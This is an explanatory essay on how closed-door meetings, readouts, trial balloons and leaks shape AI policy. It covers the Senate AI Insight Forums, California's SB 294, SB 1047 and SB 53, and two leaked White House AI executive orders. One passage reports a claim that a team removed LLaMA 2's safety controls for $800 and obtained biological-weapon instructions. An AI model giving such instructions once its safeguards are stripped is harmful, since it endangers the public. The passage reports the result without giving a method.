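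The meeting itself can attract suspicion too. Critics at home may accuse participants of helping an adversary, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom people saw as biased towards communism. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear of political attacks. Keeping remarks anonymous would not have helped, because critics objected to the conference and its funder. Guest and colleagues recommended neutral funding, guests from third countries, and participants who disagreed about how friendly the two sides should be.

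Scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought this made the recommendations more legitimate, because the conference didn't look like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else would have to accept. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad then adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement. The link between meeting and policy is much clearer here than for any of the three AI meetings. The journalists may have had little to do with it, though, since a body that funds research can set conditions for scientists without waiting for a legislature. Guest and colleagues suspected that confidentiality was usually more valuable, but advised organisers to consider the Asilomar approach when they needed wide public acceptance. A group that wants Congress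 to regulate an entire industry probably needs that acceptance.

### How a readout can mislead

Guest and colleagues also suggested publishing a readout, because it can change what each side expects of the other. An American company may skip a costly safety measure if it thinks its Chinese competitors will never adopt it, and those competitors may think the same about American companies. A public statement that experts from both countries are worried could weaken that excuse. Signatures would make the statement more convincing, but under the Rule each participant would have to agree to sign.

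The phrase "participants agreed" can mean that everyone voted for something, or only that nobody objected in the time available. If six of the 20 people at a workshop oppose mandatory testing, and time is so short that each of the six has an independent one-in-ten chance of speaking up, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. The host could then honestly believe that the room was unanimous when 30 percent of it disagreed. Privacy may make people more willing to object, but it doesn't give them more time, and they may not want to annoy the host.

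A participant who thinks the readout is wrong can't do much about it. He can say in public that people disputed the point, but he can't say who they were, so readers have to choose between his word and the host's. If he wants another invitation, he may say nothing.

The host's choice of guests can be just as misleading. Suppose the experts on a subject fall into two groups of equal size. Mandatory testing is supported by 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, so half of all experts support it. If the host invites 15 people from the first group and five from the second, on average 13 of the 20 guests will support testing. A report that "most participants were in favour" would then be accurate, but it would misrepresent the field, perhaps without the host intending it. Guest and colleagues advised choosing people who wanted to improve AI safety and would follow the meeting's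 norms. Such people may have a better conversation, but choosing guests this way could easily leave out anyone who thinks the whole project is a mistake.

A host can reduce these problems by letting participants read the summary before publication and add a sentence of dissent. It also helps to report how many participants came from companies, governments and universities. Reporting how many supported each recommendation helps too, but only if they were asked a precise question.

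### The Senate's AI Insight Forum

On September 13, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked a room of technology executives, advocates and researchers whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters that "every single person raised their hands". An executive who wanted light rules for a few risky uses could have raised a hand alongside one who wanted the government to license every powerful model.

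Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators at the first of nine AI Insight Forums. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Schumer kept out the press and the public. According to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), he and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young would guide the questioning in the morning. The other senators could not speak or question the guests.

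Two senators critical of large technology companies objected before the forum began. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on Schumer's own leadership team, argued that billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress could do it in public. She said the Senate already had hearings for this purpose, where witnesses sometimes swear an oath and senators ask tough questions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He thought Congress was inviting monopolists to explain how it could help them make more money, while shutting the public out.

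Warren objected to two separate restrictions: the public was shut out, and senators couldn't ask questions. Schumer could have lifted either one without the other. The ban on questions probably did more to limit scrutiny of what the executives said, since a senator who doubted a claim couldn't challenge it on the spot.

Schumer had said that summer that he wanted a new format because hearings built around senators' questions wouldn't work for something as complex as AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*. He wanted experts to talk to one another and look for consensus while senators and their staff listened. After the first forum, he said that he had closed it to get an "unvarnished" conversation and that he would open some of the later ones, as Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum* (2023) reported.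 In NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, Rounds said the closed format was also meant to discourage grandstanding and help senators feel comfortable asking about an unfamiliar subject. That reason didn't fit the forum well, because most senators couldn't ask questions there.

Other senators saw less of a problem. Bernie Sanders, who would host his own private briefing in 2026, said an exchange of ideas was fine. Richard Blumenthal had met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, privately before questioning him at a public hearing the day before the forum. Young challenged the critics to say who was missing from the guest list. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the guests' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. Civil rights and labour groups did attend, and Deborah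 Raji, the only academic invited, thought the organisers had taken care to balance the discussion.

The secrecy lasted a few hours. Shortly after 1 p.m., Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, quoted an attendee who wouldn't be named because of the forum's rules. The attendee disclosed that Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had raised existential risks and that IBM's Arvind Krishna had opposed licensing. This reversed the Chatham House Rule, because the source stayed anonymous while identifying other speakers. One person in the room also told The Japan Times (2023) that Raji had challenged Musk for seeming to play down worries about self-driving cars.

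Some guests spoke about the meeting under their own names. Musk called the discussion "very civilized". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, found it productive overall. She also told reporters that Musk and Zuckerberg had sat at opposite ends of a long table, and compared the seating to a very awkward wedding, according to The Star's *Tech leaders discuss AI policy in closed-door senate meeting* (2023). Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, both invited speakers, later described the meeting on their own podcast.

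Anonymous sources also disclosed the most informative exchange. Press Herald reported that Harris had told the room his team needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Meta's LLaMA 2 model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find that information on the internet. An expert could check both claims, but the public heard them only because someone broke the rules. The Chatham House Rule would probably have failed too, because the guests were so famous and reporters were waiting outside.

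Schumer's own account was more general. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he reported "some consensus", such as that the government should help pay for innovation and limit its harms. That evening, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, found little consensus on what regulation would look like. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican who had listened to the guests, told The Washington Times (2023) that no overall framework was close to agreement. These accounts are compatible, because the consensus Schumer described was on broad aims rather than a plan.

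The other eight forums ran from October 24 to December 6 and attracted less attention. Miller's record of them, based on guest lists, written statements and interviews, lets readers check how balanced they were. Around 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were prominent people from technology companies, compared with seven of the 16 at the fourth. Only two of the 21 guests at the ninth, on national security, came from civil society groups, and one came from a labour union. At the eighth, Schumer gave 17 guests up to thirty seconds each to state their probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Outsiders could not check his claim without a list of who gave which answer.

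Schumer also summed up the discussions himself. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Fifth AI Insight Forum* (Schumer, 2023), he presented "my biggest takeaways" and said the aim had never been to leave with a single solution. This was more candid than a readout written on behalf of all the participants, because everyone could see that he had chosen what to include.

The series produced little legislation, and the comprehensive law that Schumer had said was months away did not pass. The four hosts introduced a bill when they announced the second forum, but it mainly called for reports and a programme to reward people who find security flaws. In December they left broader bills to the Senate's committees. In May 2024 they published a roadmap for AI policy, which recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. Schumer had mentioned the same figure on the first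 day, attributing it only to "one person" in the room. But a national commission chaired by Schmidt had already published it in 2021, so the forum helped spread an existing idea.

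## How does a trial balloon work, and what does the reaction reveal?

When Schumer told reporters that "one person" at his forum had suggested spending $32 billion a year, the public heard the idea without learning whose it was. People who float trial balloons often arrange this. They release an idea without committing to it, watch who objects and how strongly, and then adopt, amend or disown it. The term comes from the French *ballon d'essai*, a small balloon that balloonists released before a manned flight to see which way the wind was blowing.

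In 1885 Herbert Gladstone, whose father led Britain's Liberal Party, wrote to *The Times* in support of home rule for Ireland. The reaction was sympathetic enough for his father to commit himself and the party to the policy, although historians aren't sure whether the two had planned the letter. In the 1960s the Irish justice minister, Brian Lenihan, suggested, on his prime minister's instructions, that Ireland join the Commonwealth. When the reaction was hostile, both men dropped the idea and claimed Lenihan had been speaking theoretically and only for himself.

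Amending the proposal falls between these two outcomes. Suppose an aide tells a reporter that the senator is considering a 30-day government test for advanced AI models. If developers attack the length but seem resigned to the test, she can shorten it. If half her party objects to any government approval of software, shortening it won't help. Readers of a few lines in a newspaper can't notice a circular definition or a missing budget, so a trial balloon is a much better test of whether people will accept an idea than of whether it would work.

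### Why plants need real leaks

The senator can disown the story only if readers can't be sure that it came from her office. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, explained how the US government maintains this kind of doubt (Pozen, 2013). He began by asking why the government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking classified information to the media in the 96 years since the Espionage Act of 1917, even though presidents denounce leaks and the law sets severe penalties for them.

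The usual explanation for why so few leakers are prosecuted was that they are hard to catch and that trials risk exposing more secrets. Pozen replied that agencies could punish leakers without a trial, for instance by disciplining them, but hardly ever did. He asked for records of such penalties, and the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found none. He concluded that senior officials tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them.

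One benefit of leaks is that they provide cover for plants, which the White House uses to float trial balloons, send messages to foreign governments and explain secret programmes without officially confirming them. William Daley, then President Obama's chief of staff, said in 2011, "I'm all for leaking when it's organized." Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers print 100 anonymous stories about the government in a year, of which 30 are plants and 70 are leaks. A reader who assumes that a given story came from the White House will usually be wrong. If a crackdown cuts the leaks to five, 30 of the remaining 35 stories are plants, and the same assumption is right 86 percent of the time. The White House can then hardly deny planting a story, and reporters who print anonymous stories look like its mouthpieces.

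At the time of writing, Pozen thought Obama was learning this. The Obama administration had brought most of the leak prosecutions, and critics were examining every anonymous quotation from a "senior administration official" for signs of hypocrisy.

Sagar (2013), a political scientist then at Princeton, disagreed about the cause. He thought legal and technological limits and political pressure on elected leaders better explained why the government had not stopped the leaks. The disagreement matters less for trial balloons than for secrecy law, because real leaks provide cover for planted ones whether officials tolerate the real ones or can't prevent them. Pozen was also writing about state secrets, whereas a senator's half-formed view on AI testing is not legally secret, and her cover comes from ordinary gossip in congressional offices.

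Pozen used the word "pleaks" for the many disclosures that fall between leaks and plants. He placed them on a scale by asking how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure fits the president's wishes, and how likely the president would have been to approve it. An aide who likes mandatory testing might guess that the senator wouldn't mind and, without asking her, tell a reporter that she is considering it. She would first learn of this claim from the newspaper. Outsiders have even less information for placing an anonymous story on this scale, or a leaked document such as either of the two White House orders on AI.

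### What central bank leaks show

Central banks offer a rare chance to measure the effects of anonymous disclosures, because markets react to news about interest rates within minutes. *The Economics of Public Policy Leaks* (Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder, 2023) examines 368 anonymous leaks about euro-area monetary policy that three newswires reported between 2002 and 2021. It measures how far interest-rate contracts moved from five minutes before each report to thirty minutes after it. It then compares these movements with those in about 5,000 similar periods without a leak, and with the effects of public statements by members of the European Central Bank's governing council.

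| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Do markets react? | Yes. Movements were about 60–95% larger than normal, and 15–30% larger than after members' public statements |
| Do leaks predict decisions? | On average, leaks before a meeting did not move expectations closer to the eventual decision |
| When do they happen? | Mostly around meetings, and sometimes during the "quiet period", when the bank restricts officials' contact with the media |
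| Does the bank back them up? | No. Statements that officials made under their own names tended to reverse the leaks' effects |

Ehrmann and colleagues concluded that leaks that move markets but don't predict decisions probably come mostly from insiders who are losing the argument. They also found that leaks were linked to signs of disagreement among policymakers. The ECB's Governing Council didn't seem to feel bound by what the newswires had reported. In a post on the ECB blog, they advised traders to ignore such reports in most cases.

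Ehrmann and colleagues inferred from the officials' contrary statements that the bank had planted few of the leaks. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an institution that floated an idea and disliked the reaction would also contradict it. The researchers measured only short-term effects on traders, who have money at stake and can act at once. No such market reacts to a story about AI testing, and nobody knows what share of anonymous stories about legislation are planted. Still, the senator runs the risk that a colleague who opposes her idea will float it in its least attractive form.

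### What loud opposition is worth

Suppose the senator's office does float mandatory testing, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the proposal is acceptable, meaning that enough legislators would vote for it once they had read the full text. Loud opposition is likely in either case. It has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the proposal is acceptable and a 90 percent chance if it isn't. For 100 such proposals, the results would be:

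| Reaction | Acceptable (50) | Not acceptable (50) | Chance that the proposal is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud opposition | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Quiet reception | 20 | 5 | 80% |

Loud opposition lowers the chance that a proposal is acceptable only from 50 to 40 percent. Acceptable proposals meet loud opposition 60 percent of the time and bad ones 90 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.9, or 0.67. A quiet reception raises the chance to 80 percent, because people rarely ignore a bad proposal. An author who drops every idea that meets loud opposition would drop 75 of these 100 proposals, including 30 acceptable ones.

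Organised opposition makes the reaction even less informative. A trade association employs people to object, and the cost of a new rule falls heavily on its members, so it will attack good and bad versions alike. If it protests against 95 percent of acceptable proposals and 99 percent of unacceptable ones, its protest lowers the chance that the proposal is acceptable only from 50 to 49 percent. An objection from a likely ally is much more informative. If a safety group that usually supports the senator objects to 5 percent of acceptable proposals and 30 percent of unacceptable ones, its objection lowers the chance from 50 to 14 percent. The senator should therefore pay most attention to who is objecting and whether she expected them to.

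She can also misread silence. If there is a 50 percent chance that nobody who would object sees the story, a quiet reception raises the probability to only 56 percent, rather than 80 percent. An aide could call a few likely critics to check that they have seen it.

Press coverage is a poor guide to public opinion for similar reasons. A reporter with an afternoon to write a story calls people who are likely to answer, and associations with press officers usually do. A dispute also makes better news than mild approval. Most voters will have no view on a 30-day test, and the few who call the senator's office will not be typical. A poll would reach a more representative sample, but on an unfamiliar subject the answers may depend heavily on how the pollster describes the proposal.

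### When opponents know that the author is listening

So far, we have assumed that these probabilities don't depend on how the senator plans to use the reaction. But opponents have more reason to make noise if they know she will drop anything unpopular. Reinstein and Song (2014), in *Listen to the market, hear the best policy decision*, modeled a similar problem using game theory. A policymaker announces a policy and watches an affected asset's price to learn whether the policy is good. An investor knows more than she does, but he can buy or sell to mislead her if he profits from the wrong decision. When their interests conflict, she can get honest information only by committing in advance to ignore the signal some of the time. In the main version of the model, if she starts out undecided, she should always go ahead after good news and sometimes after bad news.

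Their model is about trading, but a simplified example shows how the idea could apply to lobbying. Suppose a campaign costs an industry association 2 points. A workable testing rule would cost its members 3 points, and an unworkable one 10. If the senator drops every proposal that meets a campaign, the association will campaign against both kinds of rule, and she will learn nothing. Suppose instead that she always goes ahead when there is no campaign, and half the time when there is one. A campaign then saves the members 1.5 points on average if the rule is workable and 5 if it isn't. The association will campaign only against unworkable rules, so the senator can tell from its reaction which kind she has proposed.

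To get this information, the senator has to adopt half of the unworkable rules. She must also keep to her plan, even though by then she will know from the noise that the rule is bad. Reinstein and Song suggest that politicians can partly commit themselves by publicly staking their reputations on a policy, which makes retreat harder but not impossible. By contrast, an author floats a trial balloon because the idea will be easy to drop, and opponents who know this have a strong reason to be loud.

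Reinstein and Song found little evidence that governments explicitly tie decisions to prices, but they describe a case that came close. In November 2011 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, announced a tax on copper and silver. Shares in KGHM, which controlled all of the country's copper production, fell 14 percent that day and another 9.7 percent the next session. In January the finance ministry lowered the proposed rate after objections from the company and two other ministries, and the economy minister cited the share price in his criticism. A copper tax is supposed to take money from copper companies, so the fall showed that investors expected the tax to be expensive for KGHM but didn't show whether it would be bad for Poland.

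An author must also decide which idea to float. Sapiro-Gheiler (2022), in *Discovery through Trial Balloons*, modelled someone who has two projects to propose, chooses which one to investigate publicly, and then needs another person's approval. In this model, a trial balloon is a project that initially looks worse than the other but has a more uncertain value. Suppose incident reporting is worth either 0 or 2 points to Congress, and mandatory testing is worth either 6 or −12, with even chances in each case. Together they are worth −2 on average, so Congress would reject a bill containing both. Learning the value of reporting wouldn't change that, because the average total would still be −1 at best. But if a public trial shows that testing is worth 6, the average total rises to 7 and the bill passes. The example treats the two values as unrelated, though the model doesn't require this. It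 suggests floating the part of a bill that people could change their minds about most, even if that part is the least popular. This works only if the public discussion reveals how good the idea is, not just how many people dislike it.

### Anonymous and signed floats

Lawmakers can also ask for reactions under their own names. A lawmaker who signs a discussion draft can still change any clause or decide not to introduce the bill, but she can't deny having written it. Retreating is harder than if she had spoken through an unnamed aide, and opponents may attack her as well as the text. In return, she can publish the whole proposal, explain it and answer critics in public. The central bank findings suggest that this helps, since officials who spoke under their own names could offset the effect of an anonymous report. Markets also reacted less to a leak when officials had said more under their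 own names beforehand.

In 2026, for example, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published an AI draft in Congress that gave exact figures for which companies it covered and what counted as a catastrophe. Critics could propose different figures, and readers who disliked one clause didn't have to reject the rest. An anonymous story that the two were "considering rules for the biggest AI companies" would instead have drawn comments on whether Congress should regulate AI at all.

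People who react to a signed draft are partly reacting to its author. Some will support the Obernolte–Trahan text because a Republican and a Democrat wrote it together, and others will oppose it because they distrust one of them. An anonymous story reduces this effect only if readers don't guess the source. In June 2012, *The New York Times* reported that Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York and his staff were considering a plan to limit fracking for natural gas to five counties. The next day, the Albany *Times Union* asked in a front-page headline whether the story was a trial balloon.

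### California, from SB 294 to SB 53

California's attempt to regulate advanced AI began in September 2023, when State Senator Scott Wiener floated a proposal under his own name. He published SB 294, an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do but does not yet contain the law itself. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, explained that lawmakers sometimes use such bills to gather comments before adding the full text. Wiener had already consulted experts in industry and universities. He thought the best way to get more feedback was to "put legislative text in print", and he planned to refine the proposal through the autumn.

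The framework would have made developers of the most advanced models disclose how they tested for dangers and what they would do if they found any. It also proposed strong liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train such models, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It left many details unspecified, and Akin's *California Senate Bill 294*, a law firm's summary, noted that it didn't define a "frontier" model.

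SB 1047, which Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024, filled in the details. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would cost over $100 million. Developers would have to test these models before release and protect them from theft, and the state's attorney general could take negligent developers to court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, also describes a new state body that would oversee development.

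The bill passed the state senate 32 to 1, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) recorded in June. By late August, Silicon Valley's vocal opposition had drawn national attention to it, according to Fortune (2024). A reader of the press might have thought the bill was failing, despite the senate vote. Wiener made concessions that summer, and the California Legislature's late text only asked a consortium to plan CalCompute, and only if a budget paid for the work. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

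Newsom then asked a group of academic experts for advice. On January 7, 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, also an intent bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) stated that the coming law might draw on the group's findings. In March the experts published a draft report under their own names and invited public comments, and in June they issued the final version. They favoured openness about safety practices, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside checks. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) reported in July that Wiener now wanted companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

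| Stage | What it changed |
|---|---|
| SB 294, September 2023 | Put testing, disclosure, liability and CalCompute before the public, but without a definition of the models it covered |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Added a numerical threshold, specific duties and enforcement by the attorney general |
| Amendments and veto, 2024 | Reduced CalCompute to a plan, then showed what the governor would not sign |
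| Experts' draft and final reports, 2025 | Shifted attention from liability to transparency, with advice from people the governor had chosen |
| SB 53, 2025 | Required published safety frameworks and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers |

Floating the proposal early as SB 294 did not prevent opposition. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 five months later, Politico noted that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, already opposed it, although Wiener hoped to work with the industry. One reason may be that SB 294 was too vague to provoke the people who mattered most later. Wiener's announcement of SB 294 didn't mention that developers would have to be able to shut their models down, so supporters of open-source AI, whom that requirement later angered, could hardly warn him about it.

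There is little sign that the float caused the opposition either. It gave opponents five months' notice, but they had nearly eight more between the full bill and the veto, and companies facing lawsuits would have fought the bill anyway. SB 53 also began as an intent bill and became law, so starting that way can't explain why one bill failed and the other succeeded. SB 53 more likely succeeded because it required less and followed advice the governor had requested. Wiener learned most from the veto, but it came after a year of work on the bill.

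### What can go wrong

People may reject an idea because they have heard a garbled version of it. "The senator is considering a 30-day government test" can become "Washington wants to approve your software updates" by the evening, and an author who hasn't admitted to the idea can't correct the error. Publishing the text only partly solves this problem. The text of SB 1047 was public, yet near the end of the session its sponsor, Wiener, was still complaining of "fearmongering" about it, according to Pluribus News' *California senator urges passage of pioneering AI safety bill*. He may have been right about some critics, but a sponsor has an obvious reason to describe opposition this way.

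A trial balloon also gives opponents time. In the months before a bill appears, an association can raise money, recruit small companies to speak against it and persuade legislators to promise to vote no. Those legislators may then feel unable to change their minds, even if the final text meets their objections. Supporters get the same notice, but they have less reason to spend money on a proposal that its author may drop.

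Repeated trial balloons lose credibility. If the senator's office drops nine of every ten ideas it floats, a university engineer who knows why the tenth is unworkable may not bother to write. A trade association probably will anyway, because it pays people to write. The senator may then hear fewer objections than before, and a larger share of them may come from people who would have objected to anything.

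## What happened to two leaked White House orders on AI?

Within about six months, the press obtained drafts of two executive orders on AI. President Trump later signed both, with changes. An executive order is a written instruction to federal agencies that a president can issue without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. Both drafts and both signed orders are now public, so anyone can compare them line by line, unlike the bills that the Center for AI Policy said it had edited in private.

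### The order against state AI laws

On November 18, 2025, Trump complained on social media that overregulation by the states was threatening investment in AI. By the next day, several news outlets had a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". *Rumored Trump EO*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the text. The poster had ChatGPT transcribe the leaked PDF and only skimmed the result, so where the post differs from the signed order by a word or two, the difference could be a copying error.

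Under the draft, the attorney general would have 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Within 90 days, the commerce secretary would list state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and states with a listed law would lose part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants. The Federal Communications Commission would consider overriding conflicting state rules with a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. White House advisers would also write a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* pointed out that the order would not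 itself cancel any state law.

Critics responded the same evening. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, quoted Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that a president cannot preempt state laws through an executive order. In a statement carried by MLex (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the draft "obvious overreach" and recalled that a similar measure had lost 99 to 1 in Congress. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, warned congressional leaders that his state would sue if Trump signed the order, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. A client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025), reported that prominent members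 of both parties thought the draft too close to industry.

When that note appeared on November 24, the White House was reportedly holding the order back while Congress debated whether to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill. A statute would have achieved more than the order, because Congress can override state laws directly. The attempt failed in early December. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that the White House then turned to the order, and Trump signed it on December 11, 22 days after the draft leaked.

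The signed text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has a milder title than the draft. The main differences are:

| Part of the order | Leaked draft | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criticism of California's and Colorado's laws, and of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" behind them | Criticism of Colorado's law only; new aims of protecting children, copyrights and communities and preventing censorship |
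| Lawsuits | Against state AI laws in general | Against state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| List of state laws | Laws that conflict with the policy | "Onerous" laws that conflict with it; optionally, laws that promote innovation |
| Broadband money | Not for states with a listed law | Not for states with a listed "onerous" law |
| Other grants | Possible promise not to enforce such laws in any year a state gets the money | The same promise, for the grant's performance period |
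| Bill for Congress | No exceptions | Exceptions for otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data-centre matters, the state's own use of AI, and topics to be decided later |

The instructions to the two commissions stayed essentially the same.

IAPP's *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain* called the exceptions a notable addition, but they bind only the officials who write the bill for Congress. The task force could still sue over a state's child safety law, and the commerce secretary could still list it as onerous, a word the order doesn't define. Shelby Knox of the parents' group ParentsTogether Action was not reassured, and after the signing she compared the order to the failure to regulate social media.

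The exceptions may have been a response to critics of the leaked draft, or they may equally have been meant for Republicans in Congress who had resisted earlier attempts to block state laws and whose votes a future bill would need. The White House had three weeks to hear from both groups, so the timing doesn't indicate which explanation is right. The attack on California's law may have been cut simply out of legal caution.

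### Did the White House plant the November draft?

Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) treated the draft as a trial balloon in its headline, and Hendrix wrote that the administration was gauging reaction. Trump had raised the subject the day before. Axios had also seen a separate summary, which described how David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, would help carry out the order. The summary makes the leak look a little like a package for journalists, but staff also write summaries for busy officials, one of whom could have passed on both documents. A deliberate leak would have been useful to the White House as a warning to members of Congress that the president might act without them.

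Two facts weakly suggest that the draft was not planted. It was labeled "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", according to *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows* (Macias, 2025), and a White House spokesperson dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation. But a planted draft would normally keep its label, and officials who plant a story don't usually confirm it.

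An opponent inside the government could have sent the text to reporters, hoping that its angriest sentences would embarrass the people who wrote them. Or it could have leaked because it was widely circulated. The order gave work to the Justice and Commerce departments, two commissions and every agency that makes discretionary grants, and people in any of them might have had copies. Hendrix wrote that the administration "circulated" the draft, which could mean either a planted leak or ordinary distribution among officials. The evidence doesn't show which of these happened. Even if the White House meant to test opinion, it kept nearly everything that the critics had attacked.

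### The order on advanced models

The second order grew out of concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. An early press report on the plan appeared on May 4, 2026. The following week Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, publicly suggested that the government would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Hassett's remark worked like a trial balloon, though he may not have intended it as one, because the idea met resistance within days and the White House had never committed to it.

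Meanwhile, officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the text. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the government's tests of AI models, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Leading AI companies received briefings, and Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support. Fourlis, relaying a *Washington Post* report in Greek, wrote that technology executives were extensively involved. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, reported that the White House was still sharing the draft with private-sector representatives on Tuesday evening, two days before the signing planned for May 21.

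Much of the draft concerned the government's own computer security. The Treasury would also form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that would get it early to strengthen their defences. The period would have ended when those partners got the model, not at its later public release, as many reporters wrote. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

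The White House cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which summarised reports by Politico and *The Washington Post*, three senior officials had briefed Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, and he had signalled that he could accept the draft. Late on Wednesday he began to raise concerns that future administrations could abuse the system and that it would become mandatory in practice. He called Trump on the morning of the planned signing without telling even his own staff.

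Accounts of the other calls conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk replied that he had talked to the president only after the decision and still didn't know what was in the order. Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation was also after the decision. One of the *Post*'s sources placed both calls on Thursday afternoon, which would be after Trump told reporters the signing was off. Sacks's intervention is therefore much better established than Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

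### What had changed by June 2

Politico published the draft on May 22, the day after the cancellation, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) called the draft and the signed order nearly identical, and a line-by-line comparison confirms this.

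| Clause | Leaked draft | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Role of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Its director advises on the tests and the framework | The commerce secretary advises, through the director |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
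| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Led by the Treasury |

The remaining edits affect only form. One changes "U.S. Government" to "Federal Government", for example, and another corrects a list that had two items numbered (ii).

Several reports overstated the changes. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that the cancelled version had stricter requirements. Its sources credited Sacks with winning the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. They also said that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. Apart from the shorter window, all of this was already in the leaked draft. Sacks may have won those points earlier, but not by stopping the signing. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* correctly reported few substantive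 changes, but wrongly said that the earlier proposal would have required companies to provide access. Readers could catch these errors only because the draft had leaked.

Even the change from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it sounds, because both figures are upper limits on something no company has to do. A developer could have offered two weeks under either text. The limit matters if officials come to expect the full period, or if Congress later makes it compulsory.

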